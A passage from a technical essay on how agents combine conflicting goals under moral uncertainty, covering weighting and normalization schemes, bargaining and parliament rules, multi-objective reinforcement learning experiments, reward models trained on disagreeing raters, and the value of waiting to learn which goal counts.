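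If an agent gives paperclips a weight of 0.7 and staples a weight of 0.3, and c = 8, then the mixed factory is worth 8, the paperclip policy 7 and the staple policy 3, so the agent builds the mixed factory. If staples are scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the staple policy is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, the mixed factory 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 80 = 29.6, and the paperclip policy still 7, so the agent makes only staples. Yet an agent that cared only about staples would make the same choices on either scale, including choices between gambles.

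Multiplying the staple scores by 10 has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and moving the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to about 0.19 and 0.81. The agent's choices depend only on the product of weight and scale. A designer who announces a weight of 0.7 without fixing the units has therefore not yet determined anything about how the agent will trade one goal against the other. (Adding a constant to a goal's scores is harmless, because every policy gains the same amount.)

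Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to give money away. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which giving to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving to family scores 10. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in a theory of special obligations, on which the charity scores 40 and the family 60. Weighted by credence, the charity's total is 424 and the family's is 40. But if we divide the impartial theory's scores by 100, the charity's total falls to 28 and the family's to about 36, so the family is now preferred.

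Makins distinguishes two reasons why the theories might not determine the units. First, they may have different conceptions of what choiceworthiness is, with no third theory for translating between them. Second, even when theories share a conception, the standard method constructs a utility function from preferences between gambles, which don't determine its unit.

If two theories are compared by treating the value of a saved life as a common unit, the exchange rate between them can depend on whose life is saved. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and a prioritarian theory that values a life at the square root of its length. In their example, a drug would give someone nine more years. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one. Setting these gains equal makes one prioritarian unit worth nine utilitarian units. For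 a 64-year-old, the utilitarian gain is still 9 but the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, which makes the prioritarian unit worth nearly twice as much.

### Setting the scale by the spread of scores

Ted Lockhart proposed that the best available option should count as equally good across theories, and the worst as equally bad. Suppose three options score 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on another, and we have equal credence in each theory. If we average the raw scores, the third option wins with 50, against 49.5 for the second. Lockhart's method divides the second theory's scores by 10, so the second option wins with 9, against 5 for each of the others. This matches the intuition that an option that is nearly the best on both theories is a good hedge.

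Matching the ranges of moral theories across all possible choices is a problem because only the extremes set the scale. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99 percent confident in a bounded utilitarianism, whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people forced to live in agony. The person has 1 percent confidence in a theory that only divides acts into permissible and forbidden ones, and forbids lying. If we match the two ranges, a lie becomes as bad as those 10 billion lives of agony. This person should then refuse to lie to a murderer at the door to save their family, even if their credence in the second theory were only one in a hundred million.

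Their own proposal for theories with no common scale is variance normalization, which divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average. This is meant to give every theory "equal say" for a given credence. One argument for this measure uses theories that score all options the same and so never affect a decision. If we plot each theory as a point, with one coordinate per option, the standard deviation measures its distance from the nearest such theory. A separate argument considers a tiny increase in one theory's credence, before anyone knows how the remaining credence is distributed. The increase should improve the expected decision, as that theory scores it, by the same amount whichever theory gains, and this happens only if all the theories have equal variance.

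In the factory, variance normalization cancels any change of units, so multiplying the staple scores by 10 makes no difference. But it makes the scale depend on which options are available. Suppose the weight on paperclips is 0.52 and c = 4, so that the agent makes only paperclips. The factory then gains a slow stapling line that scores 0 on paperclips and 5 on staples. The agent would never use this line, because the existing staple plant makes twice as many staples. Still, adding it lowers the standard deviation of the staple scores from 4.1 to 3.6, while the standard deviation of the paperclip scores stays at about 4.1. After normalization, the paperclip policy is worth 1.27 and the staple policy 1.35, so the agent switches to making staples at the existing plant.

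In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) suggest measuring the spread only over the Pareto front, which would exclude the slow line. The scale would still change whenever a new plant joined the front.

### Arguments that a real scale exists

Normalization supplies a scale by convention, but MacAskill and colleagues think that many theories also have a scale that doesn't depend on convention. When someone comes to believe that animals have rights, it makes sense to say that killing an animal is much worse than they had thought, while everything else matters as much as before. We also readily understand comparisons between different people's moral views, such as the claim that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it's an abomination.

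A skeptic could reply that such remarks only compare rankings, and that Jane just ranks extramarital sex lower than James does. But rankings contain no amounts to average, and the skeptic would have to explain why even a minority credence in animal rights seems a sensible reason to avoid factory-farmed chicken. These examples refute the claim that no comparisons between theories make sense, though they don't show that every pair of theories can be compared.

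If the scores of different moral theories can really be compared, their spread can't determine how they compare. MacAskill and colleagues consider a theory that values only humans and one that also values each animal half as much as a human. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. Matching the ranges divides the second theory's scores by five, so the 100 humans are worth only 20. Anyone who came to care about animals would then have to conclude that humans matter less than they had believed.

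The alternatives are to match theories on the parts they share, such as the value of a human life here, or to posit a scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of all of them. MacAskill and colleagues defend an independent scale, which allows two theories to rank everything identically but differ in how much is at stake. Suppose someone who has always valued family above strangers comes to value everyone equally. She might conclude that strangers matter as much as family always did, or that family matters as little as strangers did. On this account, doubt about the exchange rate between theories is a kind of moral doubt, and she divides her credence among versions of each theory with higher and lower stakes.

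However, spreading credence over exchange rates isn't enough by itself, as the factory shows. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and a staple point is equally likely to be worth 1 or 10 paperclip points. On average it is worth 5.5, so the staple policy is worth 0.3 × 10 × 5.5 = 16.5 paperclip points and beats the paperclip policy's 7. In staple points, a paperclip point is worth either 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55, so the paperclip policy is worth 0.7 × 10 × 0.55 = 3.85 and beats the staple policy's 3. The same doubt leads to opposite choices, depending on which goal's unit we hold fixed. An independent scale would remove the ambiguity, but only for someone who already knew how each goal's unit might vary on it.

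Makins looks for the scale in the chooser instead. An option would be measured by how much the person desires it on the supposition that a theory is true, rather than by how much value the theory assigns to it. This is a natural way to set the factory's units, since the owner can say how much a full day's staples would matter if staples turned out to be the goal. It is less useful for an agent that has no desires beyond the component goals, because that agent has nothing else to consult. And if the switch only records what the owner decides at noon, there may be no fact about the exchange rate to discover, and whoever writes the two utility functions chooses the rate.

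### Swamping

Once two theories share a scale, the one with larger differences in value can determine the choice even if the agent has very little credence in it. In the factory with constant returns, an agent that gives the paperclip goal a weight of 0.99 still uses all the wire for staples if a staple point counts for more than 99 paperclip points.

Brian Hedden gives an example, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss, of a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If each person's happiness starts at 1, the total rises by 6 billion and the average falls by 0.5. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, someone unsure whether to maximize the total or the average should support the policy unless their credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion.

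MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would accept this complaint about a factual hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis rightly dominated the expected value of the test, because so much was at stake. If tiny probabilities of enormous value are a problem, they are a problem throughout decision theory. Makins agrees that swamping and sensitivity to stakes are "two sides of the same coin", though he considers swamping a problem to solve.

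The reply is good when the stakes are real. Teller's hypothesis and its rival shared a measure of how bad losing the planet would be. Hedden's result, by contrast, depends on equating two units that have no obvious connection, and a different exchange rate would let the average view swamp the other. When a designer picks units for convenience, one goal may dominate only because its units are small, as when staples are counted singly rather than by the box.

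### Dividing in proportion, and Nash bargaining

Other rules need no exchange rate. The simplest gives each goal a share of the resources equal to its weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that many people are strongly drawn to this rule when they divide a charitable budget between causes such as poverty and animal welfare. With a weight of 0.8 on paperclips and constant returns, proportional division sends 80 percent of the wire to paperclips and scores (8, 2). Maximizing the blend sends all the wire to paperclips and scores (10, 0). Proportional division gives both goals something, but its blended score is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, which is 1.2 below the maximum of 8.

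Proportional division doesn't depend on how useful the resources are. If a goal's score is 10 times the square of its share of wire, the 80/20 split gives the two goals scores of only 6.4 and 0.4. Proportional division also can't be used if the factory has to choose one of its three fixed plants, because there is nothing to divide.

Nash bargaining takes account of the scores themselves. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat each theory as a party to a negotiation, with a "disagreement point" that gives the score each would get if talks failed. For two goals with disagreement scores d1 and d2, the rule picks the policy that maximizes

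(u1 − d1)^p × (u2 − d2)^(1 − p).

Multiplying all the staple scores, including d2, by 10 multiplies this product by the same factor for every policy, so the agent's choice doesn't change. Suppose both disagreement scores are 0, the lowest score each goal can get. If returns are constant and paperclips get a share s of the wire, the agent maximizes s^p × (1 − s)^(1 − p). This is largest when p/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s), which gives s = p. At a weight of p = 0.8, paperclips get 80 percent of the wire, as they do under proportional division.

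The Nash rule is much less attractive when plants are fixed. If c = 4 and the agent can't randomize, each specialist policy has a product of 0, so the rule picks the mixed factory, whose product is 4. An agent maximizing the blend would reject this compromise, which gives each goal less than half of what its specialist would achieve. The Nash rule would pick the mixed factory even with c = 0.01 and a weight of 0.999 on paperclips.

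Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this result by assuming that the agent can toss coins. A toss that selects paperclips with probability p has a product of at least 5, so it always beats a mixed factory with c = 4. For a good compromise, such as c = 7, Nash bargaining and the blend both choose the mixed factory as long as the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.8 the blend switches to paperclips only, while the Nash rule randomizes. It chooses the mixed factory with probability two-thirds and the paperclip plant otherwise, for expected scores of 8 and 4.7.

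The rule's reliance on expected scores is also a weakness. With constant returns, the rule rates an 80/20 split of the wire and a weighted coin toss that gives paperclips everything with probability 0.8 as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their giving would be as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. They conclude that either those people's values have diminishing returns, in which case averaging would also split the money, or splitting isn't the better choice.

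The disagreement point is also hard to choose, because moral theories don't really negotiate and there is no actual outcome that follows if they fail to agree. One natural candidate is a lottery that gives each goal its favorite policy with a probability equal to its weight. At a weight of 0.8, the expected scores are (8, 2). If c = 4 and the agent must pick a fixed plant, no plant gives both goals at least these expected scores, so the rule has no solution.

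### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord develop an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006, a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and vote, believing that a lottery will decide the outcome and that each option's chance will equal its share of the votes. This belief gives a majority a reason to bargain with small minorities. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so a fringe option can't win by luck. In Kira's case, Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry.

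In the factory with a weight of 0.8 on paperclips, 80 delegates want paperclips and 20 want staples. They believe a lottery weighted by votes will decide, so without a deal the two sides expect scores of 8 and 2. If the mixed factory scores 4 on both goals, the paperclip delegates gain nothing from a deal, so they vote for their own plant and win. If it scores 7 on both (c = 7), the sides could agree to cast 60 votes for the mixed factory and 40 for the paperclip plant, which would raise their expected scores to 8.2 and 4.2. But the parliament actually picks the option with the most votes, so the mixed factory wins and each side scores 7. The paperclip side gets less than the 8.2 it expected from the deal, and less than the 10 it could have had by voting for its own plant.

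Newberry and Ord see it as an advantage of the parliament that it can choose balanced compromises that no weighted average would select. Whether it chooses them depends on how the delegates treat risk. With equal weights and c = 4, the lottery gives each side an expected 5, so delegates who maximize their expected score will reject the compromise, as will an agent that maximizes the blend. Delegates will accept it only if they are risk-averse.

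The table below compares the rules on the factory, with a weight of 0.8 on paperclips. The Nash row uses 0 for both disagreement scores, and the parliament row assumes delegates maximize expected score.

| Rule | Share of wire for paperclips, constant returns | Choice among fixed plants, c = 4, no coin tosses | Effect of multiplying staple scores by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 100% | Paperclips only | Switches to staples only |
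| My Favourite Theory | 100% | Paperclips only | None |
| Proportional division | 80% | No answer | None |
| Nash bargaining | 80% | Mixed factory | None |
| Moral parliament | 100% | Paperclips only | None |

### The cost of ignoring stakes across decisions

A rule that gives each goal a fixed amount of influence has trouble with sequences of decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. Total utilitarianism slightly favors killing the one person and strongly favors the extinction donation. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favors the local donation.

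| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Donate to help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny applies the Nash rule to both decisions together, she lets the two die and donates to reduce extinction risk, which is nearly ideal on both theories. If she applies it to one decision at a time, she tosses a fair coin for each, and her expected scores are (0, 0). Averaging gives the good answer either way, because it takes into account that each theory has 19 points at stake in one decision and only 1 in the other. Nobody can plan a whole life as a single choice, so a rule that works only on the combined decision has limited use. Mainly for this reason, and because of the rule's indifference to coin tosses, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer averaging with a scale set by the spread of scores, though they concede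 that Nash bargaining resists swamping somewhat better.

The parliament has the same difficulty, and its preferences can also form a cycle. Newberry and Ord give an example with three equally credible theories that rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The parliament's preference therefore depends on which pair comes up for a vote, and a series of separate votes can lead to a result that is worse by every theory's standards than the result of a different series.

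Newberry and Ord think this is almost unavoidable for any method that resists swamping. They cite a result by Nick Beckstead that, under uncertainty about facts, any rule will lead an agent to let tiny chances of enormous value dominate its choices, be too timid about large gains, or have circular preferences.

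## Experiments with agents trained on weighted goals

Researchers have trained many agents on weighted sums of conflicting rewards, first in small simulated worlds and later in language models. Nearly all of these agents had a fixed trade-off and were not waiting to learn which goal counts. An agent with a sealed switch acts like one with a fixed trade-off, so the experiments also show how an agent with a sealed switch behaves when it has to learn its policy through training.

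### A submarine that finds two trade-offs out of ten

The classic test is Deep Sea Treasure, which Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed in 2011. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time. Each move subtracts one point from a time score, and the trip ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists their original values as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124, with the more valuable ones farther away. The shortest route to each treasure is on the Pareto front, so there are ten good trade-offs between treasure and time.

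*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that a weighted sum can select only two of the trade-offs because the Pareto front is concave. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) reran the test with 11 sets of weights and averaged the results over ten trials. The weighted sum found two trade-offs, the nearest treasure and the farthest, and the Tchebycheff rule found three. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many undominated options instead of reducing them to one number, found nine.

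In this rerun, each reward counted for 10 percent less with every step of delay. The nearest treasure was therefore worth 1 with a time penalty of 1, and the farthest was worth 18.6 with a penalty of 8.6. An agent maximizing a weighted sum should pick the nearest treasure if the weight on treasure is below about 0.30 and the farthest if it is above. Even perfect training would have produced only two policies from the 11 sets of weights.

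The result depends on how the designers set the treasure values, and other researchers use a version in which weighted sums can, in principle, find every solution. The game is also very simple. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) point out that the submarine can reach only 60 squares and that its moves involve no chance. Deep Sea Treasure therefore shows that a weighted sum can miss most good trade-offs, but not how often this happens in other problems.

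Shah and Jeewa also tested a larger game called Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of shapes and the true front is unknown. The weighted sum did better there than the Tchebycheff rule. It scored 71 against 49 on a standard measure of how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies covers. In both games, agents found good policies early in training and later lost them, and the shape of the front can't explain this loss.

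### Trolleys and competing moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to act on several moral theories at once. In their grid worlds, a runaway trolley heads for a group of 1 to 10 people, and the agent can walk to a switch that diverts it toward one bystander. Under a utilitarian theory, the agent loses a point for each person harmed. Under a deontological theory, which is based on rules about acts, it loses points only for harm it causes itself. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a credence in each theory.

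As expected, the plain average was sensitive to the units of the scores. Suppose five people are on the track. Diverting the trolley scores −1 on both theories, while doing nothing scores −5 on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the deontological one. Diverting then has the higher average score if the credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2. When Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied the deontological scores by 10, the agent's choices shifted markedly. In the five-person example, this change raises the threshold to 0.71.

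They therefore tried two methods that don't need a common unit. In "Nash voting", which is different from Nash bargaining, they trained a separate voter for each theory and gave each voter the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions during an episode. The agent multiplies each voter's votes by the credence in that voter's theory. "Variance voting" applies variance normalization to each theory's values and then takes the weighted average.

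A second world offered a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley toward two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, with X people on the track | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley ranks second under both theories when X is above 2. Nash voting almost never selected it, because the voter with the higher credence put its whole voting budget on its favorite action and won. Variance voting selected this compromise when the two credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X grew. Averaging the scores in the table, weighted by credence, would also select it at X = 5 for any credence in utilitarianism between 0.25 and 0.75.

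Nash voting was also insensitive to the stakes in the original world, where the more credible theory won no matter how many people were on the track. It became somewhat sensitive to stakes when an episode contained two trolley problems, because the voters then had a reason to save votes for the second.

Variance voting failed in a different way. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory ever favors this action, but adding it often made the agent do nothing where it had previously diverted the trolley. If we treat the choice as a single decision with five people on the track, the new action multiplies the spread of the utilitarian scores by about 70 and that of the deontological scores by only 9. Dividing each theory's scores by their spread therefore weakens the utilitarian vote much more. The slow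 stapling line had the same effect on the factory.

A blend of separately trained specialists can fail in another way. In this world, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. Ecoffet and Lehman first trained each theory's values as if that theory would control all later actions, then combined them. The agent often lied and then didn't push. Lying without pushing is no better than doing nothing under the utilitarian theory, and worse under the deontological one. The utilitarian values favored the lie because they had been trained as if a push would follow, but the deontological theory then outvoted the push.

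Training each theory's values on what the combined agent would actually do next almost eliminated the problem. An agent that properly maximizes a blend evaluates whole plans, so it wouldn't tell a pointless lie. Averaging the specialists' advice one step at a time doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid such lies.

These results are qualitative. Ecoffet and Lehman used one training run for each variant, and when training was unstable, they picked the plot they considered most representative.

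### Changing the weights from one action to another

In the trolley worlds, each theory's credence was the same for every action. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, propose adjusting each theory's credence to the circumstances, separately for each action. Their paper is formal and has worked examples but no trained agents.

In one example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. Saving the insulin scores higher than saving the patient under two utilitarian theories, by 1 to 0 in the first and 4 to 3 in the second. The second theory's score for the patient comes from a simple rule about saving lives, while the other three scores depend on predictions that the robot's small computer makes badly. Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence behind each of these three scores by 0.1, then rescale so that the credences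 for each action sum to one.

The robot's credences in the two theories start at 0.6 and 0.4. For the insulin, both credences shrink by the same factor, so rescaling them to sum to 1 restores their original values, and the insulin scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the patient, only the first credence shrinks, so rescaling gives 0.13 and 0.87, and the patient scores 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient, even though the insulin scores higher under both theories.

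An ordinary blend can't produce this reversal, because an action that scores higher on every component goal also scores higher on any weighted sum of them. Szabo and Modgil don't consider the reversal a fault. They regard it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. But the robot is comparing a score from one blend with a score from another. Its doubt is also largely about facts, since the insulin matters less if a military blockade of the country soon ends. The robot could account for this by lowering the insulin's expected value under each theory, without changing its credences.

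### One reward model for people who disagree

Language model developers often combine goals without choosing any weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The people may disagree with each other, but the reward model gets no information about who made each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information "hidden context".

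With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. Training therefore averages how often people prefer an answer, not how much they value it.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users want short answers and half want long ones, and the chatbot can give four answers:

| Answer | Value to the first group | Value to the second group | Average value | Average share of alternatives beaten |
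|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Long | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| Medium but muddled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% |

The medium answer wins although neither group ranks it first. Maximizing a blend of the two groups' utilities would rule it out, just as it rules out the mixed factory at c = 3. The medium answer wins only because the muddled answer, which nobody wants, is included. Without the muddled answer, the other three tie at 50 percent. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the harm as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. In this example, the distortion is 5/3, or about 1.7.

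The reward model can also favor a majority too strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot, most of whose users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20 percent, average utility rises by 1.2 points. But answers that mention the grant lose 80 percent of the comparisons with answers that don't, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

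Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree if the disagreement acts like random noise that is similar for every answer. But they also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

They also trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested how often each model agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful, and how often it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

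| Training data | Agrees on the more helpful answer | Prefers the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both combined | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The combined model scores below the better specialist on both goals, by 19 percent of the gap between the two specialists on helpfulness and by 44 percent of the gap on avoiding harm.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores, so that disagreement stays visible. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, one model preferred harmful answers 13.4 percent of the time, down from 32.1 percent, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent. This is close to a worst-goal rule, because an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by another gets a low score. The tests measured only how the reward models ranked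 answers, not how chatbots trained on them behaved.

### Does keeping groups separate help?

Recent studies of disagreement between people have found mixed results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling raters who disagree. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when training kept every rating, by 0.229 when it averaged them, by 0.158 when it used the majority's choice, and by 0.039 when it used only ratings on which everyone agreed. In this case, averaging reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating, while discarding minority views made training much less effective.

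*PAFO* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences. It trains that model further on each minority's data to produce a specialist for each group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) ran a small test of separate models and found only a slight gain. One model for all 21 annotators predicted their preferences correctly 52.1 percent of the time, while separate models for two groups were correct 53.2 and 52.7 percent of the time. All three barely beat guessing, so the test is weak evidence either way.

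Methods that account for groups don't necessarily serve them equally well. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compared two such methods with a best-case benchmark. When the minority made up 10 percent of the data, by the minority's standard the two methods' answers beat the benchmark's 30 and 32 percent of the time, and by the majority's standard they did so 46 and 44 percent of the time.

### How far each goal falls when a language model serves two

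Researchers have also compared combined and separate training for conflicting goals. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write summaries that were both good and short, using about 93,000 pairs of summaries. In 60 percent of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, training on a weighted sum generally improved results on the heavier goal but worsened them on the lighter one.

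Their own method adjusts each training step to help both goals where possible, within limits set by the weights, and it improved both. They prove that if the method settles, it settles at a point where no small change gives a first-order improvement in the weighted sum. The method therefore still optimizes the blend, but with different training steps. On a separate safety task with a heavy weight on harmlessness, it produced slightly less harmlessness than other methods and much more helpfulness.

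Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, report how much each goal lost. They trained one model with equal weights on usefulness and harmlessness, and two "teachers" with a weight of 0.7 on one goal and 0.3 on the other. They then trained a merged model to imitate both teachers while still earning the equally weighted reward. These are the scores for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
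|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.990 | 6.006 |
| Teacher favoring usefulness | 5.153 | 5.848 |
| Teacher favoring harmlessness | 4.865 | 6.179 |
| Merged model | 5.115 | 6.176 |

The equal-weight model scored 0.163 below the better teacher on usefulness and 0.173 below on harmlessness. The merged model nearly closed both gaps. Because it scored higher than the equal-weight model on both goals, it would also score higher on any blend with positive weights. The equal-weight model had therefore failed to maximize its own blend, and much of its shortfall came from training rather than from the conflict between the goals.

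The size of the shortfall also varied between models. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, equal weights scored higher than both teachers, even on each teacher's favored goal. In every case, the reward models that guided the training also provided the scores, so the results don't show whether people would notice the difference.

A weight can also determine whether a model learns a goal at all. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools accurately and in the required format. With equal weights, it followed the format in 8.8 percent of tests. With a weight of 0.9 on format, it did so in 97.5 percent, and its accuracy didn't fall. The format reward was all or nothing, so in most groups of attempts, every attempt earned the same format score, which gave the model little to learn from. The equal-weight training had this problem even though it used the method from *GDPO*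 (2026), which puts each reward on a common scale before adding them. A larger model reached 97.5 percent with equal weights.

When goals barely conflict, the weights may have little effect. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a summarization task in which two reward models ranked answers almost independently. One training method produced nearly identical summaries regardless of the weights.

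### From fixed weights to a goal that can change

If a trained agent neglects one of its goals, the designer should check whether another policy scores higher on every goal. If one does, as in Wang and colleagues' test, the training is at fault. No such policy exists in Deep Sea Treasure, where the submarine skips the middle treasures because the weighted sum ranks them lower. The same check is just as useful for an agent whose goal is not yet settled, at least while it expects no new information.

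The experiments reveal much less about an agent that expects to learn which goal counts. Ecoffet and Lehman come closest, because their agents take the credences as an input and a designer can revise those credences without retraining. But the credences changed only between episodes, so the agents never had a reason to prepare for a change partway through. The submarine had no reason to prepare either. If it had expected to learn halfway down whether treasure or time counted, it might have chosen a route that kept both near and distant treasures within reach.

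## What the agent does while it waits for the answer

The agent in the factory will read its switch at noon. While the switch was sealed, the agent had to pick one plant and accept its scores under both goals. If it can still refit the plant in the afternoon, it can adapt the plant to whichever goal the switch shows, and its morning choice matters mostly because it affects which refits are still possible.

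### Judging a morning by the afternoons it leaves open

For an early action a, let B1(a) be the highest expected paperclip score the agent could still reach afterwards, and B2(a) the highest expected staple score. An agent that is sure to learn the answer in time gives the action a value of

V(a) = p1·B1(a) + p2·B2(a).

The agent still maximizes the same blend of goals. When the switch was sealed, it looked for the one policy with the highest average score. Now it can choose a different policy for each answer, and it averages the scores of the two. This average is never lower than the best score with a sealed switch, because an agent that knows the answer can always act as if it didn't.

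Suppose the goals have equal weights and a mixed factory scores 6 on each. If the agent sets up the mixed factory in the morning and can't undo it, the day is worth 6. The agent could instead leave the machines unset, stockpile wire and run at double speed after noon. If storage and overtime reduce the score by k points, this plan yields 10 − k whichever goal is chosen, so it beats the mixed factory when k is below 4.

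The owner might forget to set the switch, though. Let r be the probability that the answer arrives by noon. If it doesn't arrive, the agent builds the mixed factory then and scores 6 − k. The stockpile is therefore worth

r(10 − k) + (1 − r)(6 − k) = 6 + 4r − k,

and it wins when k is below 4r. With one chance in four of an answer, the agent will pay at most 1 point to wait.

The 4 in that formula is the difference between the best the agent can do with the answer and the best it can do without. This difference is the value of the information, and it varies a lot from case to case:

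| Case | Best without the answer | Best with it | Most the agent will pay to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal goals, c = 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Two equal goals, c = 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Two equal goals, c = 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Weight of 0.9 on paperclips, c = 6 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten equal goals, compromise scores 1.1 on each | 1.1 | 10 | 8.9 |

(If the answer is uncertain, multiply the last column by r.)

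In the bottom row, an agent that can count on an answer will give up almost nine tenths of the day's output to get it. So poor compromises come from answers that are late or unlikely, and from choices that can't be postponed. For example, if the machine supplier takes orders only until nine, a switch that moves at noon is no better than a sealed one.

A hint can also be worth waiting for, but only if it is accurate enough. Suppose the agent gets a hint at noon that names the right goal 80 percent of the time. Following it scores 8 on average, so the agent will give up as many as 2 points to get it. If the hint is right only 60 percent of the time, following it scores 6, the same as the mixed factory, so the agent will give up nothing. The forum post that tied an agent's caution to its expected information gain was therefore only roughly right, because a 60 percent hint changes the agent's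 beliefs without improving its decision.

At eleven o'clock the stockpiling factory has made neither product, and by evening it will have made only one, so waiting doesn't look like moderation either.

### Working while the answer is late

Most agents can do something useful while they wait. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies this case as a kind of assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistance game as one where a person and an assistant act in a shared environment and have the same reward, but the assistant starts out unsure what that reward is. Turner and colleagues build on the version that Rohin Shah and colleagues analyzed in detail. They also assume that the person announces the true reward at a random time that doesn't depend on the assistant's actions, and that the assistant learns nothing about the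 reward before then.

One example is an Uber driver between customers, who doesn't know the next destination but can wait near many likely customers. Another is an empty restaurant, which can prepare for a range of orders before anyone sits down.

The value of a waiting policy provably splits into two parts. The first is the reward the agent collects before the announcement, averaged over the possible goals. The second is how well the agent could serve each goal from where it is when the announcement comes, also averaged over the goals. As the expected announcement moves further into the future, the second part fades, and the agent can't do better than maximize the average reward across the goals. By contrast, an agent that cares equally about all future time gives the first part no weight.

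The factory can show how these parts trade off. Suppose it runs for many days, and each day counts γ times as much as the day before. A fixed mixed plant scores 6 a day on both goals forever. A flexible plant scores only x a day on both goals while the agent waits, but 10 a day on the right goal afterwards. Each night there is a probability q that the owner announces the goal. Waiting another day with the flexible plant costs 6 − x, and it buys a probability q of gaining 4 points on every later day. All the later days together count γ/(1 − γ) times as much as today, so the flexible plant is better when

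6 − x < 4q·γ/(1 − γ).

The table gives the lowest daily score the agent will accept while it waits.

| Chance of an answer each night | Average wait | Patient agent (γ = 0.99) | Impatient agent (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | 0 | 4.2 |
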